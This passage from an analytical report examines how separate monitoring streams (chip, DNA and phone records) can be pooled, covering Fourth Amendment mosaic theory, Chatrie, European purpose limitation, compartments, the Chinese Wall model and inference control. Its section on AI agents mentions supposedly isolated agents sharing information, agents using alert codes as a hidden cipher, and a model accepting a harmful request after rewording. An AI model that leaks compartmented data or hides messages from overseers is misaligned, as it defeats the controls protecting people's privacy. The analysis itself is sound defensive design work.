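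ICE has argued that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, does not apply when the records carry advertising identifiers instead of phone numbers. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) calls this argument spurious because others can re-identify the people behind the identifiers. The research on movement traces supports this objection. Records that place an identifier at one house every night and one laboratory every day may be enough to identify the person.

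In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they demand phone location data from a company. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that the ruling leaves open whether the government may still buy equivalent data like any other customer. Laperruque and Ringrose think payment should make no difference, but they expect litigation to take years, partly because agencies keep their purchases secret, so potential challengers rarely learn of them. They would prefer Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would require a court order for such data. The House passed a version in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

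Data purchases matter for divided monitoring because keeping the data separate relies heavily on private archives. A rule that stops the government from demanding every customer's DNA orders gives little protection if the supplier, or a company that later buys the supplier, may sell them.

### A common recipient

Two narrow reporting duties could also bring records to the same agency without anyone intending to pool them. The following is an inference from how the duties work, and there is no public evidence that an agency has joined the records this way.

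Under the 2026 DNA policy, suppliers report flagged orders to federal authorities. Earlier US guidance directed suppliers to the FBI, whose field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction, and keeping that channel would be the natural choice. Under the proposed Chip Security Act, companies would report evidence of diversion to the Commerce Department. Commerce's export agents already investigate smuggling with the FBI, since 2023 through a joint strike force on sensitive technology, so a chip lead could also reach the FBI. The FBI can use a national security letter to learn who subscribes to a phone number. The FBI would have received each record lawfully, and any investigator with access to both files could join them by address.

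Data could also be pooled at the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of both chips and certain genetic material from dangerous organisms. A DNA supplier with foreign customers may therefore already report to the same bureau as a chip exporter.

Only flagged records would be shared this way, which is a substantial protection, but a flag on one person's record can still expose bystanders when the shared field is a place. The biologist's own order raised no flag. But a colleague in the same building might place an order that did, and an investigator who searched for the address would then find the biologist's server and perhaps her phone.

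### Is combining legally a new act?

If every office obtained its records lawfully, someone who objects to the pooling has to identify what was unlawful. The US Privacy Act of 1974 provides part of an answer because it treats disclosure as a separate act. An agency may not disclose a record about a person without that person's consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers a "routine use" that the agency has announced in advance and that is compatible with the reason for collecting the record. Another covers a law enforcement agency's written request for particular records.

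The Act protects citizens and permanent residents but not companies, so it would not cover a chip-registry entry that lists only a business. It also lets an agency share a record among its own employees who need it for their work. An agency that receives two data streams separately may therefore face few legal obstacles to combining them, which makes the common recipient the easiest of the five routes to defend in court.

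The Fourth Amendment is harder to apply. A government action counts as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Judges traditionally assessed each step of an investigation separately. If the police opened a door, moved a couch and turned it over, a court would examine each action on its own. On that approach, three lawful acquisitions are still lawful after someone combines the results.

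The main challenge to this approach is the mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment, under which a series of acts can amount to a search even if no single act does. The D.C. Circuit adopted it in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), where investigators had tracked a suspected drug dealer's car by GPS for four weeks without a valid warrant. The government argued that anyone could have seen the car on public roads. The court answered that no stranger would in practice observe a whole month of someone's movements, and that together those movements reveal more than each does separately. For example, a trip to a gynaecologist followed by a visit to a baby-supply shop suggests much more about a woman than the first trip alone. The court took the idea from the government's secrecy cases, quoting *Sims*.

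Their colleague Judge Sentelle objected that the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero. Quist had made the same argument about classified compilations. The coin example refutes both arguments.

The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012) but mostly avoided the mosaic theory. The majority based its decision on officers physically attaching a device to the car. Five justices, however, wrote or joined separate opinions that considered the tracking as a whole. Justice Alito thought four weeks was clearly too long but did not say what period would have been short enough.

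In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police obtained a robbery suspect's past locations, 12,898 points in all, from his phone companies, without installing a device. The Court held that acquiring seven days of such records was a search, and declined to decide whether acquiring records for a shorter period would be. In *The Mosaic Theory’s Two Steps*, a 2021 survey, Wilson reads the decision as a revised mosaic theory, under which a court would first ask what a type of data could reveal if someone aggregated it, and then whether the data in the particular case did reveal it.

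### Kerr's objections and the reply

The law professor Orin Kerr named the theory in this setting and became its best-known critic. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2012) accepts that the concern behind it is legitimate but argues that courts should keep assessing each step separately. He argues that assessing the steps together would raise many questions that courts could not answer well while technology keeps changing. Three of these questions are especially awkward for pooled monitoring.

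A court would have to decide which acts of data collection to consider together. *Maynard* involved one device and one investigation, but the biologist's records come from a chip registry, a DNA supplier and a phone company, under three different laws, and private businesses collected some of the records. It is unclear whether a court should add up data from several kinds of surveillance, or count one agency's collection against another.

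The court would also need to set a time period. If an analyst joins a DNA order from 2027 to a phone call from 2034, the inference may be just as good as if the two acts were closer together.

When one step is unlawful, a judge can remedy it by excluding whatever that step produced. If only the combination of steps is unlawful, it is hard to identify which evidence to exclude. Officers also might not know that they needed a warrant until they had already gathered too much.

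David Gray and Danielle Keats Citron replied that drawing lines is a problem throughout Fourth Amendment law, and no worse here than elsewhere. They also proposed a test that avoids counting. As Wilson describes it, a court would ask whether a technology's abilities, scale and cost give it the capacity for broad and indiscriminate surveillance. If so, any use of it would be a search. Kerr later moved in a similar direction with a "source rule", under which obtaining even one fact from a protected type of record would count as a search.

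Gray and Citron's test seems better suited to pooling, because a court could apply it to the linking system itself. A single DNA order is of little use for mass surveillance, but software that links every order to every phone for a few dollars per person is very useful for it. A court would still have to decide how much capacity is too much.

### How the lower courts divided

After *Carpenter*, some judges asked what a type of data could reveal, and others asked how much of it the police had obtained. Wilson found that many courts had taken the first approach. Washington's supreme court rejected time limits as arbitrary. In a case about cameras that read number plates, the highest court in Massachusetts accepted that aggregated data can amount to a search, but said it could not specify how detailed a picture the data would have to give.

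Baltimore's police hired aeroplanes to film most of the city during the day. A federal judge declined to consider the flights together, partly because the planes did not fly at night, which left gaps in the footage. The full Fourth Circuit reversed in 2021, holding that the police could use the footage to deduce the whole of people's movements. Its reasoning comes close to a ruling on pooling, since officers could identify the people who appeared as dots in the footage by comparing it with street cameras and other police data.

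Courts have split more sharply over cameras on utility poles. In 2021 the Seventh Circuit held that using them to watch a house for about 18 months was not a search, and it was openly sceptical of the mosaic theory. A year later the First Circuit divided three to three on whether the same type of surveillance was a search.

### *Chatrie*

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Chatrie*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, the police had no suspect and obtained a geofence warrant. It required Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied data without names for 19 users. Officers cut the list to nine and received two hours of those users' movements, then cut it to three, including Okello Chatrie, and received their names.

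The government argued that obtaining a two-hour record of someone's movements reveals too little to count as a search. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected this argument. Even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, she wrote, and the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much the government finds. She added that a time limit offers little protection when officials can choose any two hours from an all-encompassing database, because access to all of it gives the government "a virtual panopticon".

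In a footnote, the majority raised several of the questions that troubled Kerr. If police could obtain six hours of location data without a warrant, it asked, could an officer request six hours in the morning and six more after lunch, and would the limit double if federal and state investigators were both on the case? The Court gave these problems as a reason not to exempt any amount of data from the warrant requirement. Kerr, who had filed a brief supporting the government, called the opinion surprising and expansive in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*.

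Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling in *Chatrie v. US* may be the practical end of the mosaic theory. If collecting two hours of location data is already a search, courts don't need to consider what many days of it would reveal together. Matthew Tokson, in Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), welcomes the result but thinks the Court went too far in dismissing duration. A police officer may photograph a house from the pavement, and a hidden camera that films it for months differs only in how long it watches.

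The argument that pooled streams are protected still depends on the mosaic theory. *Chatrie* protects one type of record, however little of it the police obtain, but does not establish that several unprotected records become protected when someone joins them. The Court also did not overturn its 1970s decisions that people have no constitutional privacy in the numbers they dial or in their bank records, because they voluntarily gave that information to a company.

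Laperruque and Ringrose find two questions in the new ruling: whether the data is highly sensitive, and whether the person shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. On that reading, the biologist's phone locations can't be demanded without a warrant. Her DNA order probably can, since she sent the sequence to the supplier so that the supplier would read it. The paperwork for her server has an even weaker claim to protection. An analyst might be able to guess at her family's illness without using anything that *Chatrie* protects, because that guess came from the DNA order and a list of calls, linked by an address. Her lawyer could argue that a pooled archive is itself an all-encompassing database, but no majority of the Court has yet adopted that view.

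One line of cases does treat later use as a separate event. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit held that the government needed a separate Fourth Amendment justification to search for a particular American in stored messages it had lawfully collected under Section 702. In a ruling made public in January 2025, the trial judge decided that the FBI's searches in that case had required a warrant, but she allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. Chatrie may lose for the same reason, which Just Security notes is why Carpenter lost.

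### Purpose limitation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and bars it from processing the data further in a way incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the organisation must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards. A DNA supplier that screened an order for biosecurity would struggle to justify using that order to study the customer's family health. The test applies when data is reused, so it doesn't require anyone to decide how many records make a mosaic.

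The exceptions to purpose limitation cover much of what catastrophe monitoring would involve. The regulation lets governments pass laws that override it for national security, defence or the prevention of crime, if those laws are necessary and proportionate. Police work falls under a separate directive, which lets authorities reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorises it and the reuse is proportionate. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so an intelligence service's own handling of data is largely outside EU data protection law.

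The Court of Justice of the European Union has narrowed the security exception where private companies are involved. In *Privacy International* (2020), it held that a state may not make telecoms companies pass everyone's communications metadata to its intelligence agencies in bulk. In a companion case, it allowed governments to make companies retain everyone's metadata for a limited time, during a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. In 2022, in an Irish murder case, it held that the police could not use data retained for national security to investigate ordinary serious crime, because the strict conditions for keeping the data would otherwise have meant very little.

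Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has given the clearest answer on whether combining data is a new act. Police in Hesse used software from the American company Palantir to search across their databases, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. In February 2023 the court held that automated analysis interferes with people's rights separately from the original collection, because linking records can produce new knowledge about a person. The interference becomes more serious as the law allows more kinds of data and more open-ended methods, and serious interference is allowed only when there is a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own.

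That approach would suit monitoring streams well. It allows pooling, and a credible sign of a planned attack with a pathogen would presumably meet the standard. But it requires a legislature to authorise and limit the combination, on top of the laws that created each stream. American law has no general equivalent. The plaintiffs in the SAVE case won because particular statutes barred the pooling, and Congress could amend those statutes.

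### The charge of inconsistency

Governments cite the mosaic effect to justify keeping records secret, but critics accuse them of denying it when they collect records about citizens. Just Security makes this accusation about the NSA's bulk collection of call records. Judge Richard Leon had applied mosaic reasoning to that programme in *Klayman v. Obama* (2013), writing that records that once revealed only a few scattered tiles of information about a person now reveal an entire mosaic of the person's life.

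In 2026 the FBI defended withholding file numbers because a reader could link them into a partial mosaic. The same year, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court in *Chatrie* that one stop at a doctor's office does not identify the reason for the visit. That is true, but a single file number also reveals little by itself. What either reveals depends on what other information the reader has, and the government usually has more than a member of the public who requests records.

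The government's position is defensible because the two areas of law apply different tests. A freedom-of-information case depends on whether disclosure could cause harm, and judges defer to the agency's prediction. A Fourth Amendment case depends on whether someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and in the bulk-collection cases the government relied mainly on the old rule that people have no such expectation in the numbers they dial. A lawyer can accept that call records are revealing and still argue that the Constitution does not protect them. One can also believe that a hostile intelligence service will misuse a mosaic and that one's own police, under supervision, will not.

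The charge therefore fails as a claim about legal doctrine, since nothing obliges a court to use the same test for both, but it holds as a claim about facts. Whether combined records reveal more than separate ones does not depend on who benefits from the answer, so an agency that has sworn in one court that the effect exists should not call the pieces trivial in another. The same standard applies to the agency's opponents, some of whom dismiss the effect as speculation when an agency withholds a document and then rely on it to argue against surveillance.

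The rule for classifying compilations suggests a fair way to hold both sides to the same standard. Applied in reverse, it could require an agency to state, before it pools monitoring streams, what new facts about people the combination would expose.

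## How compartments and need-to-know rules work, and where they leak

Where the law permits pooling, or doesn't address it, the separation between monitoring streams depends on who may open which record. Military and intelligence agencies have long controlled this with two main tools, compartments and need-to-know rules. A compartment is a set of information closed to everyone not specifically admitted to it. A need-to-know rule limits access to people whose tasks require the information. Both mainly protect one record at a time, but the mosaic effect comes from combining records.

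### One request, step by step

Suppose an analyst who investigates chip smuggling asks for the biologist's call records, and the office that holds them follows the American rules for classified information. (Many monitoring records would be unclassified, but an office could apply the same checks to them.)

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which is an official finding that he can be trusted with secrets up to a certain level. The finding usually follows a background investigation. Under *Access to Classified Information*, a 1995 US executive order, an employee must also have a need-to-know. The IT Law Wiki lists a signed nondisclosure agreement as a further condition.

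If the call records form a compartment, a reader needs both a high enough clearance and admission by name from someone who controls the compartment. Software can check both. Each record and each reader has a level and a set of compartments. A reader can open a record only if their level is at least as high as the record's and their compartments include all of the record's. A report that draws on chip, DNA and call records would carry all three compartment labels, so only someone admitted to all three could read it.

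Under a need-to-know rule, whoever holds the records must judge whether the analyst's task requires them. A smuggling case might justify looking at calls between the biologist and a chip dealer, but hardly at her calls to a clinic. The holder usually knows less about the case than the analyst does, so an analyst who gives a plausible reason probably gets the records most of the time.

Permission to read information does not include permission to share it. An analyst who holds information under originator control must ask the office that produced it before passing it on. ODNI's *ICPG 710.1* bases the decision on whether the new recipient's mission requires the information. ODNI's *ICD 710* requires control markings to stay attached when someone copies the information into a new format, unless the originator agrees to remove them. Originator control may be the most useful of the rules for separate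 monitoring streams, because it gives the DNA office a veto over what the chip office does with a DNA record.

The system also logs who opened each record and when. An auditor can use the log to find out that an analyst read a record he didn't need for his work, but the log doesn't prevent the access.

### How treaty inspectors protect what they learn

International monitoring bodies have similar rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial chemical plants, whose owners worry about their trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the OPCW to demand only the minimum data it needs and to circulate confidential information internally only on a strict need-to-know basis. Inspectors may not record things they notice by chance that are unrelated to compliance. Plans and photographs needed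 for inspecting a single plant can be kept locked up there. Headquarters must store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant, as far as effective verification allows.

Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017), no one is entitled to confidential information because of rank alone. The organisation logs each reader with the date and time, and gives written authorisation, case by case, for access to the most sensitive category. It must notify a country at least 30 days before an employee gains access to confidential information about that country. It also needs the country's written consent to reclassify anything the country supplied.

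The policy addresses the mosaic effect directly. A report based on several confidential documents must normally carry at least the highest classification among them, and a higher one if combining them has made the result more sensitive. The person who writes the report makes the initial judgement.

The Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, warned in an early assessment that the convention's need-to-know principle would probably be ineffective without supporting procedures. The registers, codes and notice periods are such procedures.

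The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces IAEA texts that contain comparable rules. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency may give specific information about a country only to its own board and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties. If a country considers some design information especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine it on the country's premises so that the agency need not keep a copy. The model Additional Protocol, the basis for agreements that give inspectors wider access, also provides for "managed access". The country and the agency can arrange a visit to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still establish whether there is undeclared nuclear material or activity.

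These rules are better at keeping information inside the IAEA than at separating it within the agency. Need-to-know limits analysts to the information their task requires, so a broad task justifies broad access. Under the state-level concept, some analysts evaluate a whole country, so they have a legitimate need to know almost everything the agency holds about it. The same would happen in catastrophe monitoring if an office were assigned to find any sign of a planned attack.

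The OPCW can also protect a country by warning its government that a new employee will see its files. The biologist would get no such warning, because a monitoring office that warned every person it looked into would alert the plotters.

### Access that depends on what the reader has already seen

A financial analyst who has studied one oil company's confidential plans should not then advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the financial industry's rule against this into a mathematical model. The model groups records into one dataset per company and puts the datasets of competing companies in the same conflict class. The system keeps a table *N* whose entries all start as false, and *N*(*u*, *r*) becomes true when reader *u* opens record *r*.

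When a reader asks for a new record, the system compares it with every record he has opened before. It grants access only if, for each of those records, the new one is in the same dataset or in a different conflict class. He can open any record first, but each record he opens rules out the other datasets in its conflict class.

In monitoring data, each person could be a conflict class containing three datasets, which are that person's chip records, DNA orders and call records. The table shows five requests by one analyst, in order.

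| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The biologist's chip record | Allowed | He has opened nothing yet |
| An older chip record of hers | Allowed | Same person, same stream |
| Her DNA orders | Refused | Same person, different stream |
| Her colleague's DNA orders | Allowed | Different person |
| Her colleague's chip record | Refused | He has now seen the colleague's DNA orders |

The third decision matters most because it stops the analyst from linking her server to her research. The system should give the same refusal whether or not she has ever placed an order. Otherwise, he could infer from the refusal that she had.

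Brewer and Nash proved that the minimum number of readers is the number of datasets in the largest conflict class, which is three here. An office may need more, because if all three analysts open her chip records first, none of them can then read her DNA orders.

The model is harder to apply to people than to companies. The system must know which records concern the same person before it can keep them apart, so someone has to link records across all three streams and store the results. That index would be a very attractive target, and any link it missed could let an analyst combine records that should be kept apart. The colleague's DNA orders may also reveal what the whole laboratory is working on. Treating the laboratory as one conflict class would prevent this but would lock analysts out more often.

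Information can also get around the wall through a shared file. Suppose a second analyst has opened the DNA orders of both the biologist and her colleague. The first analyst copies a line from the biologist's chip record into the colleague's DNA file, and the second analyst reads it there. He now knows something from both of the biologist's streams, although neither analyst opened a forbidden record.

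To prevent this, Brewer and Nash let a user write to a dataset only if he can't read identifiable information in any other. An analyst who can read files on two people can't add a note to either, which would make most investigations impractical. Kessler pointed out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992) that under this rule a user could write to only one object, and only in the early stages of the system's use. His modified version relaxes the restriction and adds new walls as information moves.

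Brewer and Nash exempt "sanitized" records, which disguise the company they concern. They assume that sanitizing works as long as there is enough data to hide the origin. The re-identification studies suggest that this assumption is optimistic for records about people.

### Names in one office, contents in another

Medical researchers often need to combine records but rarely need to know whose they are. Data-linkage programmes in Australia and Wales therefore follow what Australian statisticians call the separation principle, under which nobody works with both the identifying details and the content. A typical version has four steps:

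1. Each organisation splits its file into two parts. One contains names, addresses and dates of birth, the other contains the content, such as diagnoses, and a record number connects them.
2. A linkage team receives only the identifying parts and works out which records belong to the same person.
3. The team gives each person a meaningless code, which the organisations attach to the content.
4. Researchers receive the combined content with the codes, but no names.

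The linkage team would learn that the biologist appears in all three monitoring streams, but not what she ordered or whom she called. The content team would see an unnamed person with a server, fragments of the Huntington's gene and a call to a neurology clinic. If it found signs of an attack, it could ask a third office to approve releasing the name.

This protects her identity but doesn't prevent the inference, because the content team can still guess that this person's family has a fatal disease. An exact sequence or a server's location could also lead the team back to her name. The two teams must also stay separate. *Double Blind Comparisons* raises this concern about a related encrypted system, in which one party stores and matches the records, another holds the key, and the two can decrypt everything if they work together.

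### Limits on how far a search can spread

Rules can also limit the search itself. In the NSA's telephone programme, an analyst could start only from a number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a specified terrorist group. One of 22 designated officials had to approve the number. The hop limit then restricted how far from that number the search could go.

If everyone has *k* contacts and no two people share any, a search of *h* hops reaches *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ʰ people. With 100 contacts each, two hops reach 10,100 people and three hops reach 1,010,100, so removing the third hop cuts the total by about 99%.

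The NSA searched from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012. On the same assumptions, two hops from 300 numbers would reach about 3 million people, and three hops would reach about 303 million, nearly the whole US population at the time. Real networks overlap, which lowers these figures, but they also contain hubs, such as a voicemail service or takeaway restaurant, that can each connect thousands of strangers. Analysts therefore need to exclude such numbers as well as count hops.

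Other parts of the programme weakened these limits. The NSA could put the results of approved searches into a second database, the "corporate store". Results accumulated there, and trained analysts could search them without meeting the suspicion standard again.

In 2009 the government told the surveillance court that the NSA had also been comparing incoming call records with an automated alert list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the standard. Officials had treated the standard as a rule for analysts searching the archive and had not applied it to the automated check of incoming records. For several months the court required the NSA to get its approval for each search, except in emergencies.

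A hop limit covering several monitoring streams would have to count steps from one stream to another. Going from a DNA order to an address, then to a server there, then to the server's other users takes three hops, even if each office sees only one of them. Large data centres and university switchboards would be the hubs, since each connects many people.

### Where compartments leak

The simplest leak is a conversation. Two analysts in different compartments can share what they know, and no log will record it. In the coin example, each analyst alone knows nothing about the secret, but one sentence between them is enough to reveal it. The OPCW forbids staff to discuss confidential matters where they can't control the surroundings, which helps against eavesdroppers but not against two colleagues who both want to talk. METR found in an investigation that supposedly isolated AI agents can share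 information too.

One person can also learn too much over time. An analyst who transfers to the DNA office after two years in the chip office may still remember an address. An ordinary need-to-know check covers whether his present task requires the record, but doesn't account for what he remembers. Brewer and Nash give the example of an analyst who has to take over from a sick colleague. A fixed list of permissions can't show whether this is safe, because it doesn't include what the analyst has already opened. Their table *N* does, but only for records he opened on that system. The 30-day notice that the OPCW gives countries also covers staff transfers, so a government at least learns when someone's access is about to widen.

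Compartments have supervisors, and a senior official may oversee several compartments. At the OPCW, the Director-General makes the final decision on anyone's need to know. According to The IT Law Wiki, American officials can waive the need-to-know requirement for former presidents and vice presidents, historical researchers and some former policymakers.

System administrators may have even broader access, since they maintain the computers that enforce the rules. Edward Snowden had worked as a system administrator at the NSA before he gave journalists the documents that exposed the telephone programme in 2013. The agency's director later said it would cut the number of administrators by about 90%, mostly through automation. Another remedy is to require a second person's consent, as the OPCW's policy does for copies of its most sensitive documents, although a standing order can replace the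 individual consent.

Every alert releases some information from the compartment it came from. If the DNA office sends alerts about one customer in 1,000, an alert about the biologist gives the recipient about 10 bits of information about her (log₂ 1,000), even if it includes no reason. The absence of an alert reveals almost nothing. The recipient may also guess the reason for an alert from which office sent it.

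*Double Blind Comparisons* also shows how an office can limit what an answer reveals, using the example of a pregnant fighter pilot. When a flight dispatcher asks whether the pilot can fly a combat mission, the personnel office asks the hospital, which replies only that she is limited to transport aircraft and may not do aerobatics. The personnel office then tells the dispatcher only that she is unavailable. Information can still leak in both directions. The personnel office has seen a list of restrictions from which a doctor might guess the reason, and the hospital may learn from the wording of the question that its patient is aircrew.

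Compartments don't control what their readers can find elsewhere. An analyst who can't open the biologist's DNA orders may find her research on her laboratory's website, and an agency with no access to the metadata archive may be able to buy her phone's location history from a broker. Brewer and Nash's system assumes that a reader knows only what he has opened on the computer, which was already a simplification in 1989.

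### Why nobody can check every inference in advance

It would be safer to work out which combinations reveal a secret and block only those. This is the aim of inference control, a branch of database security. Suppose an office never releases individual records but will say how many people in a group have had a DNA order flagged. The biologist's laboratory has three members, *A*, *B* and *C*, and the office gives three answers:

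- Among *A* and *B*, one person has had an order flagged.
- Among *B* and *C*, one person has.
- Among all three, two people have.

No single answer exposes anyone, but the first and third together show that *C* has had an order flagged. The second then shows that *B* has not, so *A* must have.

To check whether a set of answers is safe, an auditor has to consider every combination of yes-or-no values that fits them. If a person has the same value in all of those combinations, the answers reveal that value. Three people have eight possible combinations, while 100 people have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Shortcuts exist for some types of question, but Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan showed in 2000 that the general problem for yes-or-no facts is computationally intractable. Known methods can take exponentially longer as the number of people grows.

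Refusals can leak information too. Suppose someone asks only how many of *A* and *C* have had an order flagged. An answer of zero or two would expose both, while one would expose neither. If the office refuses only when the answer would expose someone, its refusal reveals that *A* and *C* have the same status. The office therefore has to decide whether to refuse without looking at the answer, which here means refusing every question about two people.

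Pooled monitoring records are harder to check than counts. With *n* records there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and what each one reveals depends on general knowledge, such as that Huntington's disease is inherited and that neurologists treat it. A checker would need to know everything the reader knows. If it also has to reason with arbitrary rules of first-order logic, no program can settle every case.

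An office can still check a short list of named combinations. It could, for example, prevent anyone from viewing a customer's DNA sequences together with calls to medical practices. That would have protected the biologist, but the list would miss any combination nobody had thought to include. The practical alternative is to limit how much any reader can combine, which again requires walls and query limits.

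### Applying the rules to AI agents

Brewer and Nash insist that the "subject" in their model must be a person, not a program, because otherwise someone could open two conflicting datasets by running two programs. A designer can easily make this mistake with AI agents by giving one agent credentials for chip records and another credentials for DNA orders, then having both report to the same supervising model. That model receives information from both sources, so the access rules must restrict what reaches it.

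Separate credentials are easier to enforce on machines than on people. Software can issue each agent a key that works for one stream and one case, then cancel it when the case closes. The software must also check the rights of the person making the request. Brewer and Nash discuss Clark and Wilson's earlier rule, which ties permission to a combination of user, program and data. Under that rule, an official entitled only to chip records could not get DNA orders by asking an assistant that has access to both.

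Forgetting is also easier to enforce with agents than with people. An operator can erase an agent's session and start the next case with an empty one, while a person can't unlearn the biologist's address. One model could then do the work of all three analysts in separate sessions that share no memory. This works only if the agent saves no notes and nobody trains the model on the case files, because erasing a session removes neither saved notes nor what the model learned in training. The audit log also outlasts the session, so it needs its own compartment that the agents can't read.

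A narrow message format limits what one agent can tell another. An alert with four levels of urgency and eight reason codes has 32 possible forms, so it carries at most five bits, far fewer than a written summary. But if an agent used the codes as a cipher, six alerts could supply the roughly 28 bits needed to single out one person in the United States. The system therefore also needs to limit the number of messages, and it should send them at fixed times so that their timing carries no information. Each alert has to identify a case, so the designer must also replace names and addresses with case numbers that mean nothing to other agents.

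Software can apply originator control more consistently than people do. It can label everything an agent writes with the restrictions on everything it has read in that session, so a paraphrase would keep those restrictions, unlike the "Project Titan" note, which lost them. But an agent that reads widely will soon produce reports that almost nobody is allowed to open, and officials would then be under pressure to remove the labels.

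Need-to-know decisions are harder to entrust to a machine. An experienced records officer may notice that a request makes no sense for the case, but a language model may accept a harmful request after the user rewords it, as Claude did in the Chinese case. Copies of one model are also likely to share weaknesses, so a wording that works on one may work on all of them.

Deterrence is also weaker for AI agents than for human staff. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and they face punishment for breaches. A model has no obvious equivalent, so the penalties have to apply to the people who operate it. A weekly audit may catch a curious employee after a few dozen improper searches, but an agent could make millions in the same week, so agents need a fixed limit that stops them automatically.

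Automation also makes the administrator problem worse, because one change to the software can alter the rules for every agent at once. After the developer of Mali's platform removed the warrant check, no clerk was left to ask for the court order. A safer system would require two separate offices to approve any change to an access rule.

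## What separation costs in threats missed, and what pooling gains

Compartments that protect records from misuse also hide them from people who might have recognised a threat in them. A simple model shows that the number of threats missed this way depends on how rare plotters are and how many leads investigators can follow.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose 10 plotters live in a country of 100 million people. Three monitoring streams each flag a plotter with probability 0.6 and anyone else with probability 0.001, and all flags are independent.

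If three separate offices each act on their own flags, a plotter escapes only when all three miss him, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 0.064. On average the offices find about 9.4 of the 10 plotters. They also flag about 300,000 innocent people.

If the offices compare their flags and act only on people with at least two, a plotter meets this test with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, and an innocent person with probability about 3 in a million. This pooled rule finds about 6.5 plotters and raises about 300 false alarms.

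Separate offices therefore find more plotters, but only if someone investigates every alarm. If the country can investigate only 1,000 people a year and picks them at random from the separate offices' list of 300,000, it will find a plotter about once in 32 years. The pooled rule produces a list short enough for the country to investigate everyone on it.

A rich country could afford to hire enough investigators to check every flag if the alternative might be an engineered pandemic. At one day each, 300,000 checks would occupy about 1,200 people for a year. But an investigator who checks a flag will want to see the person's other records, so separate offices that pursued every flag would join the files of 300,000 innocent people, compared with about 300 under the pooled rule. Sharing a few flags can therefore intrude on fewer people than keeping the systems strictly separate and investigating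 every flag thoroughly.

The pooled rule looks much worse without the assumption of independence. Suppose one million people, such as scientists who use both synthetic DNA and large computers, each have a 5% chance of being flagged in each stream, while everyone else still has a 0.1% chance.

| Rule | Plotters found | False alarms if flags are independent | False alarms with the group of scientists |
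|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 9.4 | about 300,000 | about 439,000 |
| At least two flags | 6.5 | about 300 | about 7,550 |
| All three flags | 2.2 | 0.1 | about 125 |

The scientists make up 1% of the population but account for 96% of the pooled rule's false alarms. Because of her job, the biologist would be about 2,400 times as likely as most people to be on the list. With 1,000 investigations a year, the country would now find about 0.9 plotters instead of 6.5. The offices could discount flags on scientists, but a plotter with the skills to cause a catastrophe may well be a scientist.

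The 0.6 detection rate is the least certain number, because nobody has data on enough plotters to measure it. Even if a stream had flagged three of five known plotters, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The pooled rule would find fewer than one plotter in ten at 15%, and nearly all of them at 95%.

The model also assumes that every plotter leaves traces in all three streams. The pooled rule would never find someone who appears in only one. The rule depends on correct links between records, and a false link can give an innocent person a second flag. But the model understates what full pooling might achieve. In the coin example, neither record is suspicious by itself, so no office would raise a flag, and only someone who read both records could discover the secret.

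### The two hijackers

The best-documented case of harm from keeping data separate concerns Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of its report on the attacks, traces what each agency knew about them. The CIA tracked Mihdhar on his way to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. It knew he had a US visa, and a cable in March reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not tell the FBI about the visa or put Mihdhar on the State Department's watchlist.

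On 11 June 2001, analysts met FBI agents in New York investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of an American warship, the USS *Cole*. An FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane", showed them surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why anyone had been following the people in the photographs. Jane had read NSA reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office, so she did not tell the agents about them.

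A CIA analyst at the meeting, "Dave", knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him and he didn't volunteer it. He later told investigators that he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

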